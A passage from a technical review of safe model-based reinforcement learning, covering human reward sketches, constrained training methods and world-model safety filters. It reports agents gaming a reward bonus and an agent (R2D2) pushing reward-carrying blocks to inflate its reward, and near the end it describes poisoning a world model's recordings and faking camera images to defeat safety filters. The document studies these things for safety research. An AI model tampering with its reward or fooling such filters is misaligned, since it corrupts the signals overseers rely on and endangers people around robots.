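The agent also found a fault that the search in imagination had missed. The sketches rewarded being near an apple, so an agent that followed them exactly would stand beside one forever. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose to 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 within 15 steps, as it would when an apple vanished. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, which it could repeat. The search for high-reward clips missed this because it left out the bonus. Designers have to search with the complete reward to find such faults.

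### Blocks that carry the reward

In a second version of the arena, the danger is that the agent interferes with its own reward. Two red blocks stand on the floor, and the distance between them sets the agent's reward. To send a reward of r, the environment places them about 1 + r metres apart. If the agent bumps into one block, the environment corrects that block's position at the next step, but moving the other makes every later reward in that run wrong. Any contact with either block counts as unsafe.

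R2D2 learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible. The reward for this stayed high until the end of the run and outweighed the reward for apples, so R2D2 barely learned the task. ReQueST was the only method that could collect apples here. It had more safety violations than on the platform, which Rahtz and colleagues attribute to how hard the blocks are to avoid in the smaller arenas.

Part of ReQueST's advantage came from using a different source of reward. Its reward model scored images, so moving a block could not raise the score. The study did not include a model-free agent trained with the same reward model. Such an agent would also have had no incentive to push the blocks, but it would still have bumped into them while learning, which practice in imagination avoids.

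### Whether safe recordings can show danger

A person can only judge danger that the dynamics model can depict. To test whether the model needs recordings of accidents to do so, Rahtz and colleagues removed every run that contained a fall or a touched block, retrained the model and collected new sketches. The agent's safety did not change significantly in either version of the arena.

The likely reason is that the contractors gave −1 for getting close to the edge, without waiting for a fall, so recordings of careful walks near the edge are enough to show the behaviour they penalised. Similarly, if the two-path robot's model can show the robot driving along the edge, a person can use knowledge missing from the recordings to label the drive unsafe, even if the model wrongly predicts that the robot never falls.

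This works only if something visible comes before the accident. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor is safe until its gripper opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording drops of plastic cups instead, hoping that the model generalises.

Driving videos show how the method could fail. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) found in *ReSim* that driving models trained only on careful human driving tend to show a safe outcome whatever the car does. When they told an earlier model to steer off the road, its video did not follow the command. A person judging that video would label a dangerous command as safe, and the reward model would learn the mistake.

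To fix this, they added examples of dangerous driving from a hand-written simulator. They trained the model on about 4 million clips of real driving and 88,000 simulated clips, some of which had random steering and speed. The model could then generate realistic video of a car leaving the road, and human judges preferred its videos of bad driving to those from other models. The simulated clips also made it follow ordinary driving commands more accurately.

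Designers of agents that use software tools can choose which dangers to simulate. *SafeAgent* (2025) describes a language model that simulates the results of an agent's actions. In the adversarial version, the model receives a description of the task's risks and writes results that contain them, such as an email with a phishing link. This requires no recordings of real attacks, but someone must think of the risk first.

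### The cost in human time

In the apple experiment, exploration took 94% of the human time. The sketches took only a small part of that time, and the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 of them. Designers can reuse a dynamics model for other tasks in the same environment, so a new task might need only a few hours of new feedback.

Exploration is harder to scale. Twenty people could share the work because anyone can walk around a platform, but few can fly a helicopter through aerobatics. More data also improved the dynamics model only gradually, and one trained on 100,000 runs still produced some blurred scenes. Planning a 15-second run took about 15 minutes on 50 machines, which is far too slow for a real robot.

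Later work has mainly tried to make the feedback more efficient. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) asks people to compare pairs of planned behaviours instead of labelling steps. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) also uses comparisons, but lets a person create the behaviour. In its method, DROPJ, the person drives a car inside the world model for a few minutes and deliberately goes off the road. The person then sees pairs of short clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.

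The reward model turns the difference in total reward between two clips into a probability:

P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

If only the first clip is safe, the target probability is 1. If both are safe and the first is better, the target is 0.75. A reward difference of 1.1 meets the target of 0.75, but a target of 1 keeps pushing the rewards further apart, so the reward model learns to put safety ahead of speed.

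Kazantzidis and colleagues also ran ReQueST with a real user on the car-racing game. Its best result took the user 102 minutes of labelling and 242 minutes of waiting for the computer to generate clips, while DROPJ took about 66 minutes of comparisons and 5 minutes of driving. The car drove on grass less when the user was asked about safety than with plain comparisons, but it also covered less road.

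The agent itself visits no unsafe states during DROPJ's training, but some of the 600 recorded drives used to train the world model went off the road on purpose. More dangers also required more human work. When the researchers added potholes and other cars, the number of comparisons rose from 500 to 1,500, or almost four hours of work. These tests were still in a video game, and both Rahtz's team in 2022 and Kazantzidis's in 2026 leave real robots to future work.

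### Dangers that the video hides

Nobody can label a danger that never appears in the imagined video, such as the crack in the platform that the robot's camera can't detect. A blurred danger can be just as hard to learn. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw a value of 0 whenever a clip became too blurred to follow. A harmless view of a wall also gets 0, so a danger that the model always blurs would count as neutral. In DROPJ, people skip unclear clips instead. Two people who judged the same 600 pairs both skipped 172 of them, partly because the clips were unclear. Skipping avoids false labels, but it gives the reward model no information about whatever those clips should have shown.

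Wrong labels on dangerous clips do more harm than other mistakes. DROPJ still worked when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, but it failed when more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. The two people disagreed on only about 2% of the questions they both answered, so ordinary human error may be tolerable. But a model that consistently shows a danger as harmless would mislead everyone in the same way. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone.

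People can also reward the model's mistakes. If an imagined agent reaches its goal sooner by passing through a wall, someone asked which behaviour is better may choose that one. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking which clip is more physically realistic, and using the answers to correct the world model. Most of the questions cover situations where the predictions of an ensemble of world models differ. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%. A world model learned entirely from such answers needed about a million of them, supplied by a program that knew the true rules, to match or beat one learned from 1,000 recorded steps.

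People judging whether a video is realistic can notice a car driving through a wall, but not that a plausible video has left out a hidden crack. Judging realism also doesn't help when people see everything and still fail to recognise the danger. The red blocks were easy to spot, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise.

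## Keeping an agent within safety limits while it learns

An agent that can recognise danger may still have accidents while it learns to avoid it. The number of accidents depends on how often they happen and how long the training lasts:

violations in training = violations per real step × number of real steps

A learned model can reduce the number of real steps an agent takes, but this prevents accidents only if the accident rate per step doesn't rise enough to offset the reduction. Suppose a robot without a model takes 1,000 real steps, 200 of them at the edge of a drop. If each step there carries a 5% risk of falling, the robot falls about 10 times. A robot with a model might need only 250 real steps, but if the model wrongly predicts that the edge is safe, the robot may take all 250 there and fall 12 or 13 times.

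Evidence is mixed on whether model-based agents have fewer accidents while they learn. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, a model-based agent, and tested it in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach goals without touching obstacles. LAMBDA's rate of unsafe steps during training was similar to that of model-free safe methods, but it trained for 1 or 2 million steps, while they trained for 10 million, or 100 million with the most complex robot. If those rates held throughout each run, LAMBDA took 5 to 50 times fewer unsafe steps in total. However, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) found that MBPO, another model-based agent, learned about as efficiently as the paper's own safety-focused agent but had more accidents, because MBPO isn't designed to prevent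 them.

### A limit on the average is not a ban

Most of these methods solve a constrained problem. The agent maximises its expected return J while keeping its expected cost J_c below a limit d:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The cost is usually 1 for each step in a forbidden state and 0 otherwise. For the two-path robot, J_c is the chance of a fall per crossing, which is 0.185 on the edge path and 0 on the inner path.

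The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty that adjusts during training. The policy maximises J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), and after each round the multiplier λ changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(J_c(π) − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it, and μ sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so the edge path is worth 0.594 and the inner path 0.478, and the designers allow one fall in 20 crossings. With μ = 1, λ starts at zero and rises by 0.135 in each round that the robot uses the edge. The inner path becomes the better choice once λ passes 0.62, which takes five rounds, and the robot exceeds its limit in all five.

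After that, λ fluctuates around 0.62. The robot uses the edge for 27% of its crossings and falls once in 20 crossings on average, which is within the limit. A ban would rule out the edge altogether. Standard limits can also be loose. In LAMBDA's tests, the limit was a cost of 25 per run of 1,000 steps, so a robot could touch obstacles 2.5% of the time and still count as safe.

A model lets the agent predict safety violations before they happen. LAMBDA uses violations in imagined rollouts to adjust the penalty weight λ, and a planner can reject a sequence of actions before executing any of them. Both methods depend on the model predicting the violation.

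### Staying where recovery is possible

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, define safety as the ability to return the system to a goal state, such as a pole standing upright. Their agent may explore only in states from which its policy can do this.

To identify these states, they use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers v throughout a region bounded by one of its levels, the system can't leave that region and eventually reaches the goal, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The true next state is unknown, so the agent checks the condition with a Gaussian process:

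v(μ(x, u)) + Lβσ(x, u) < v(x)

Here μ is the predicted next state after action u in state x, and σ is the model's uncertainty. The factor β makes the error margin wide enough to contain the true next state, and L is an upper limit on how fast v can change. As a simplified example, suppose v is the pole's angle, ignoring its speed. If the pole leans at 10 degrees and the model predicts 8 degrees, give or take 1, the action passes. If the pole leans at 25 degrees and the model predicts 23, give or take 4, the action fails because the pole might end up at 27.

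The agent then tries the action it is least certain about among those that keep it inside the region. The new measurement narrows the error margins, so more states pass the check and the region grows. The system stays inside the region throughout learning with a probability the designers choose in advance.

Berkenkamp and colleagues' safety guarantee assumes that the environment is deterministic and changes smoothly, that the error margins are correct, and that the designers supply a Lyapunov function and a policy that is safe in some small region. In their experiment, a simulated pole never fell during learning, although the initial policy came from a physics model that understated the mass and left out friction. They used narrower error margins than their theory requires, so the experiment had a weaker guarantee than the theorem provides.

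The method is hard to extend to complex robots because it checks the condition on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a pole's angle and speed require 10,000 checks, while 12 variables would require 10²⁴. The method also doesn't suit the two-path robot, whose falls are random and abrupt.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it isn't yet a safety violation but will lead to one whatever the agent does, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to stop. Their method, SMBPO, adds a penalty to MBPO that makes the agent avoid both violations and irrecoverable states. The designers only have to list the violations, since the agent finds the irrecoverable states by looking ahead in its model.

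After a violation, the imagined run stays in the unsafe state and receives a reward of −C at every step. The penalty has to be large enough that no reward collected beforehand can make up for it:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and H is the longest possible delay between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. The penalty C has to grow with this delay because discounting shrinks later penalties more. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if the delay is at most 10 steps and 1.73 if it is at most 100.

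The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the model's set of predictions always includes the true next state, and that the agent plans for the worst prediction in the set. Planning for the worst case made the agent explore too little, so the working version averages over the ensemble instead, and the proof doesn't cover it. The working version also collects its first data by taking random actions. On four simulated robots, SMBPO had a fraction of the violations of model-free safe methods, with similar or better returns, but some violations still occurred. A larger C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

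### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

LAMBDA draws five plausible versions of its world model, runs the same policy in each, and scores the policy by the highest return and the highest cost among the five. The optimistic estimate of return encourages the agent to try promising behaviour, while the pessimistic estimate of cost keeps it away from behaviour that might be dangerous.

Suppose the five models estimate the risk of each edge step at 0, 0, 1, 4 and 20%, as in the earlier example of an unfamiliar square. The most optimistic return for the edge path is 0.857, so it looks better than the inner path. But the most pessimistic chance of a fall is 59%, far above a limit of 5%, so the agent rejects the edge. If more data showed that the true risk was 1% per step, the chance of a fall would drop to 3.9% per crossing and the agent could use the edge.

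The method assumes that at least one of the sampled models is close to the truth. It doesn't need a safe starting policy, so it has to learn which states are unsafe by entering some of them. By the end of training, LAMBDA was the only agent compared that met the safety limit in all six tasks, though it failed to learn one of them, pushing a box to a goal. How to meet the limit during training remained an open question. One suggestion from As and colleagues is that designers could tell the agent in advance which states are unsafe, so that it might learn to avoid them from imagined experience alone.

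### Discarding plans that cost too much

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds costs to DreamerV3. One version of the agent plans with a modified cross-entropy method, sampling 500 sequences of 15 actions and predicting the reward and cost of each. If enough sequences meet the cost limit, it selects the ones with the highest return among them. Otherwise, it selects the sequences with the lowest cost. Another version trains a policy in the model with a Lagrangian penalty and acts without planning.

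The planner scales the predicted cost of 15 steps up to a full run. With a cost limit of 2 per 1,000 steps, a 15-step sequence passes only if its predicted cost is below 0.03, so a 3% chance of touching an obstacle is enough to reject it. Huang and colleagues explain that they did not set the limit to zero on camera-based tasks because a learned cost model predicts a small positive cost even in safe states. Every plan would then fail the check, which makes a strict ban difficult to enforce with an approximate model.

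SafeDreamer is known for producing trained policies with nearly zero cost, a measure of unsafe behavior. In a car-racing game, where the cost counts steps on which a wheel skids, the trained agent averaged 0.04 per run, compared with 580 for DreamerV3, and lost less than 2% of the reward. In a harder driving task, it cut the cost from 56 to 0.4 but lost about a fifth of the reward. These results don't cover training, which starts with data from a random policy. Huang and colleagues say that the agent behaves safely from early on, but that doesn't mean it had no accidents.

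### Exploring to extend the safe set

A pessimistic agent that never acts near the safety limit can't correct its estimate of the risk there. ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore explores before it pursues rewards. In the first phase, the agent considers only policies whose worst plausible cost is within the limit, and picks the one whose results its model is least certain about. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies meet the limit. In the second phase, the agent maximises reward among the policies that now qualify.

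ActSafe assumes at least one safe policy to start from, smooth dynamics and a model with correct error margins. Under these assumptions, it guarantees with high probability that the expected cost stays within the limit in every training run. Because the limit applies to an average, individual runs can still exceed it. For example, if a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, the robot can fall in one run out of 20 without violating the guarantee.

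With a Gaussian process, ActSafe had no safety violations during ten exploratory runs on each of two simple control tasks. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty earned more reward but violated the limits. The camera-based version uses an ensemble of neural networks and starts with 200,000 steps that are exempt from the limit, because a network with random weights can't predict what is safe. If 1% of those steps were unsafe, the warm-up alone would include 2,000 violations. As and colleagues compare this warm-up to collecting data under supervision before the agent acts on its own.

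After the warm-up, ActSafe had much lower costs than LAMBDA and slightly lower rewards. In the same tests, SafeDreamer's trained policy had higher costs and lower rewards than LAMBDA, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported that SafeDreamer had 94% lower costs than LAMBDA-style agents, with similar rewards. These results may not conflict, because Huang and colleagues gave the robots a second camera and used a cost limit of 2 instead of 25. However, each team ranked its own method first.

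### Newer methods and what they assume

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) introduces SPOWL, which compares each plan with a cautious policy instead of a fixed limit. It trains that policy with a Lagrangian penalty. The agent carries out a plan only if its predicted reward is at least as high as that of the policy's own action and its predicted cost is no higher. Otherwise, it follows the policy. This protects the agent when the planner is worse than the policy, but both rely on the same learned cost estimates, so an error in those can affect both. Early in training, the policy itself may be dangerous, and a plan that is only slightly less so can pass. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between staying safe and learning an accurate model, which requires visits to potentially unsafe states.

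Safety also depends on what the model learns to predict. SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, which doesn't reconstruct observations, and adds networks that predict costs. The 2026 survey *Towards Safe World Models* warns that two histories can lead to the same reward prediction but differ in information the agent needs to act safely. Training on costs reduces this problem for dangers the designers have defined. When Huang and colleagues removed image reconstruction from SafeDreamer, its costs stopped falling, which suggests that predicting the whole image helped it detect hazards.

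In DROPJ, the 2026 method described earlier, people record the dangerous drives so that the agent doesn't have to make them.

| Method | What it starts with | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | A safe policy and a Lyapunov function | None on a simulated pole |
| SMBPO | A list of unsafe states | Fewer than model-free methods, but some |
| LAMBDA | A cost signal | Similar rate to model-free methods, over fewer steps |
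| SafeDreamer | A cost signal | Begins with random actions; nearly none at the end |
| ActSafe, Gaussian process | A safe policy | None in ten runs per task |
| ActSafe, camera images | 200,000 exempt steps | Unlimited in the warm-up, low afterwards |
| SPOWL | A cost signal | Allows some while the model learns |

The two methods with no safety violations both started with a safe policy and were tested on small simulated systems. The other methods had to learn at least some of what was unsafe.

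### What 20 safe steps can show

Suppose the robot has taken n edge steps without a fall. The 95% upper limit on the risk is the highest risk p at which such a run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 20 steps, p is about 14%. At that risk, the robot would fall on 45% of its crossings and the edge path would be worth 0.47, so a pessimistic agent takes the inner path.

| Edge steps without a fall | Upper limit per step | Upper limit per crossing |
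|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 1.0% |

To show that the risk is at most 1% per crossing, the robot would need to make about 300 crossings, or 1,200 edge steps, without a fall. As a rule of thumb, showing that a risk is below p takes about 3/p safe trials, so showing that the risk is below one in a million per step would take about 3 million safe steps.

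A world model can't shorten this test by itself. A model fitted to 20 recorded steps could generate a million imagined crossings, but n would still be 20. It can apply evidence from one place to another, which is how ActSafe extends its safe set, but only if the two places behave alike. For example, a robot driving a centimetre inside the edge learns little about what happens a centimetre beyond it.

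The test can also cause the accidents it is meant to rule out. If the true risk is 1% per crossing, the robot will fall three times on average in 300 crossings, with only a 5% chance of not falling at all. Even if the true risk is 0.1%, it will fall at least once about a quarter of the time. An agent that has to stay safe while learning can't run such a test freely, so it may have to avoid the edge even if it is perfectly safe there.

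### Prior knowledge and simulators

Since the agent can't collect all the evidence safely, some of it has to come from elsewhere. According to As and colleagues, safety without any prior knowledge is unrealistic. Designers can provide a safe starting policy, a list of forbidden states or a filter that blocks dangerous actions. They can also use records from other robots. If those robots have already taken 1,200 safe steps on the same kind of edge, this robot may not need to repeat them, provided its wheels grip equally well.

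Prior knowledge can be inexact, as in the example of the pole with the wrong mass, but it has to be right about the region where the agent starts. If a starting policy seems safe only because its past users were lucky, every guarantee that depends on it would be unreliable.

As and colleagues suggest getting the first safe policies from a simulator or from demonstrations. In a simulator, the robot can fall as often as necessary while it learns to steer, so it should fall less often on the real platform. But designers can't use the simulator to measure dangers it leaves out. Suppose it correctly shows that slipping causes a fall in 0.5% of crossings. To keep the total risk at 1%, the designers must still show that all other causes add no more than 0.5%. That takes about 600 real crossings without a fall from any of those causes, twice as many as testing the total directly.

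Another option is to make real violations harmless. With a safety harness, the robot could take its 1,200 edge steps and be caught whenever it fell. A car can't practise near real pedestrians this way. Its developers can use dummies instead, but then they need evidence that real pedestrians behave like the dummies.

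## Safety filters computed inside a world model, and what they guarantee

A safety filter checks every action before the agent carries it out, whereas a limit on average cost still allows an occasional accident. The filter lets an action through if the agent could still avoid failure afterwards. Otherwise, it replaces the action with one from a backup policy that only tries to stay safe. Because the filter is separate from the policy that proposes actions, it can filter actions from any policy, or from a person steering a robot by hand.

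Engineers traditionally compute safety filters from known equations of motion, mostly to prevent collisions. A world model extends these filters to failures that nobody has equations for, such as a spilled drink. But the filter can then allow a dangerous action if the model predicts wrongly.

### The safety value

The calculation starts with a failure margin l(z), a number that is positive if state z is acceptable and negative if it is a failure. The safety value V(z) is the lowest margin the agent will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. That lowest margin is either the current one or the lowest one after the next step, whichever is smaller. The agent can't change the current margin, but it can choose the action that leads to the best next state z′:

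V(z) = min( l(z), maxₐ V(z′) )

If V(z) is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failure. Control engineers call this kind of analysis Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

Suppose the robot's platform slopes downwards at the rim. The robot can stay in the middle or move near the rim. From near the rim, it can go back to the middle or move onto the slope. On the slope, it slides to the floor no matter what it does, and it stays there.

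| State | Margin l | Best next state | Safety value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | −1 | Floor | −1 |
| Slope | 1 | Floor | min(1, −1) = −1 |
| Near the rim | 2 | Middle | min(2, 3) = 2 |
| Middle | 3 | Middle | 3 |

A robot on the slope hasn't fallen yet, so its margin is positive, but its safety value is already −1. The filter therefore lets the robot move from the middle to the rim and blocks the step onto the slope. A filter that used only the margin would allow that step and intervene too late.

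The minimum also keeps good steps from outweighing a fall in V, which enough of them can do in an ordinary value because it adds up rewards.

### Lifting an open bag of sweets

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, computed this value in the latent space of a world model. Their robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles, and spilling even one sweet counted as a failure. They recorded 1,300 attempts: 1,000 random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. They then labelled by hand the images that showed a spill.

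A small network learned the margin from these labels, with the loss:

loss = mean over safe states of max(0, δ − l(z)) + mean over failures of max(0, δ + l(z))

The loss is zero when every safe state has a margin of at least δ and every failure has a margin of at most −δ. A table of safety values would be impossible here, because each latent state consists of 98,304 numbers. The researchers instead trained a network to estimate V by reinforcement learning, using imagined steps that started from recorded images. They used a slightly different equation, which ensures that the calculation has a single solution:

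V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min( l(z), maxₐ V(z′) )

When γ is close to 1, this equation is almost the same as the original. Training the filter caused no new spills, but the world model had needed recordings of real spills to learn how they happen.

The filter was tested on a deliberately bad policy, trained to imitate a person who lifted the bag by its closed end. This was harmless in the demonstrations because the opening was sealed. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts, often losing most of them. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. The bad policy's spill rate with the filter is still uncertain, because 4 spills in 15 lifts are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%.

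In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one run, the safety value gave an early warning by turning negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The margin turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36% to 20%.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised these as bags of sweets, but that the model had not learned how a stiffer bag moves.

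Random outcomes are a separate problem because when the model predicts several possible next states, the filter averages their safety values. Suppose the margin is 1 on the platform and −1 on the floor, and the two-path robot can't leave the edge path once it has started. The robot crosses safely 81.5% of the time, so the edge path has a safety value of 0.815 − 0.185 = 0.63. The filter allows this path because, with these margins, it blocks only actions that lead to a fall more than half the time. Nakamura and colleagues mention the stricter option of using the worst of several sampled outcomes instead of the average.

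A new kind of failure normally requires a new safety value, but *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains one filter for many possible failures. The user provides an image of what the robot should avoid, and the filter treats sufficiently similar latent states as failures. The researchers calibrate the similarity threshold on pairs of images labelled as similar. Their statistical guarantee covers how often the filter recognises a similar state, but not the learned safety value, which predicts whether the robot can still avoid that state.

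### When the model predicts an escape

The model may also predict an impossible escape. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that had to avoid two areas. The recordings never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. A filter that relies on such a prediction gives the action a good safety value and allows it.

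Checking whether the predicted state looks unfamiliar doesn't solve this, because a car in a safe place looks ordinary even when the step that took it there should raise suspicion. In a related test, a filter that checked only the familiarity of the predicted state accepted 44% of unsafe states as safe. The same method accepted 12% when it checked the state and the action together.

The method that Seo and colleagues propose measures how much an ensemble of networks disagrees about the next latent state, leaving out the randomness that each network predicts by itself. If this disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter treats the step as a failure:

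new margin = min( l(z), κ(ε − u) )

κ is a positive constant. If a state has a margin of 1, u is 0.8, ε is 0.5 and κ is 1, the new margin is −0.3. The safety value then works backwards from unfamiliar steps as well as known failures, so the filter also keeps the robot out of states from which it couldn't avoid an unfamiliar step. In the related test, this filter accepted 5% of unsafe states.

The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recorded runs held back from training. In one task, the researchers held back 100 runs. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stayed below. They then set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. In at least 95% of new runs like the recorded ones, at least 95% of the steps should then count as familiar.

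This guarantee limits false alarms but not how many dangerous steps the filter misses, because nobody has recordings of the unfamiliar ones. The threshold still matters a great deal. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3 in the related test, the share of unsafe states that the filter accepted rose from 5% to 56%. When they lowered it by 0.3, the share of safe states that the filter rejected rose from 7% to 15%.

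In a larger simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar steps | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

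Treating unfamiliar steps as failures cut the failure rate by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but the robot still failed one attempt in five. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures because it intervened so often that the robot left more than a quarter of its attempts unfinished.

The method also reduced failures on a real robot arm playing Jenga when the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. When even the backup action leads to an unfamiliar step, an extended version of the filter stops the robot so that a person can take over. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, but it may not be for a car on a motorway.

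### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the step is familiar. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone, which the model's training data didn't include. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, because all the networks made similar predictions based on the normal speed. Seo and colleagues' filter therefore didn't intervene, and the car hit an obstacle.

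The error appears only when someone compares the predictions with what really happens. After each step, Cao and Bansal's filter measures the distance between the latent state ẑ that the model predicted and the latent state z that the encoder computes from the new image. It then evaluates the next action pessimistically, using the lowest safety value within a distance q of the next prediction:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

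The distance q grows, up to a fixed maximum, when recent predictions have been poor, and shrinks when they have been good. On the platform with the sloping rim, if q were large, the slope would lie within q of the state near the rim. That state's safety value would then fall from 2 to −1, and the robot would keep away from the rim.

The researchers compared four filters on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each filter under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. All four filters prevented many failures under normal conditions. In another condition, the model received camera images that were 10 steps (about two-thirds of a second) old. Cao and Bansal's filter then prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other three.

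In a simulated task with similar disturbances, the filter based on disagreement had fewer failures than their filter, though it often stalled the robot.

A filter that learns from its errors also cannot improve until an error occurs. The two-path robot may take several steps along the edge path exactly as the model predicted and then fall. The fall is the first large error, so the filter has no earlier warning.

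Cao and Bansal prove only a loose limit on how often the prediction error exceeds q. With the settings they used on the robot, the theorem guarantees that in at least 75% of runs, the fraction of steps on which the error exceeds q is at most 0.45 plus 17 divided by the number of steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts changing the robot's actions. Cao and Bansal say that their method provides no formal guarantee of safety.

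### Blocking safe actions

A filter that blocked every action would prevent most accidents, but the robot would be useless. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied how many safe actions a filter has to block because its latent state lacks the necessary information. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike.

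The overlap measure groups similar latent states and actions into cells, then calculates the share of safe steps that fall in a cell with at least one dangerous step. For example, if 40 of 100 safe steps share a cell with a dangerous one, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell would have to block those 40 safe steps to block every dangerous step in the data.

Researchers tested three safety filters in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball past a block to a goal. The block's position changed between runs and was visible only in the camera images. The first filter used the planner's own latent state. For the second, they also trained the world model on safety labels. The third had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

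Each filter gave every action a danger score and blocked the action if its score reached a threshold. To let through at most 2% of dangerous actions, the researchers set the threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 known dangerous actions.

| | No filter | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | – | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions blocked | – | 30% | 32% | 16% |
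| Dangers from the block let through | – | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 72% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending at a wall | 37% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending at the block | 11% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

With the filter that used the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. The other two filters prevented more collisions with walls, but they stopped the ball before it reached most of its goals.

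All three filters let through about 2% of dangerous actions overall, as intended. But the filter that used the planner's latent state let through 15% of the dangers caused by the block. In a test on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The world model had discarded the block, although the images showed it. A filter can therefore meet an average guarantee while missing one kind of danger far more often than the rest.

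A stricter limit on how many dangerous actions get through makes the filters block more of the safe ones. When the researchers allowed only 0.2% of dangerous actions through, the filter with the separate encoder blocked 28% of safe actions, and the filter with the planner's latent state blocked 67%.

The experiment covers only one maze and one world model. The 2% limit applies only to random actions like those in the recordings. A planner doesn't choose at random, so it may more often pick actions that the filter wrongly accepts. Mootz and colleagues leave a guarantee for planned actions to future work.

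### Attacks on world models

An attacker can also cause these errors on purpose. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* divides the work of a world model into six stages, from collecting data, through prediction and planning, to updating the model after an action. It lists published attacks on each stage.

An attacker who can add recordings could make a danger look familiar and harmless. If the two-path robot has recorded 5 falls in 100 edge steps, adding 900 forged safe steps would lower the estimated risk from 5% to 0.5%. An ensemble trained on these data would probably agree on the wrong figure, so a filter based on disagreement would let the robot use the edge. An attacker could also alter the camera images so that a robot near the sloping rim appeared to be in the middle of the platform. The filter would then let it move forwards, and it would slide off.

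Calibration assumes that new situations resemble the recorded ones, so it offers little protection against an attacker who deliberately creates situations that don't. The survey also warns that components which share a representation and training data can fail together. A filter that uses the planner's world model has this weakness. A separate encoder would help only if the attacker couldn't alter its data or the camera images too.

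### Guaranteed safe AI

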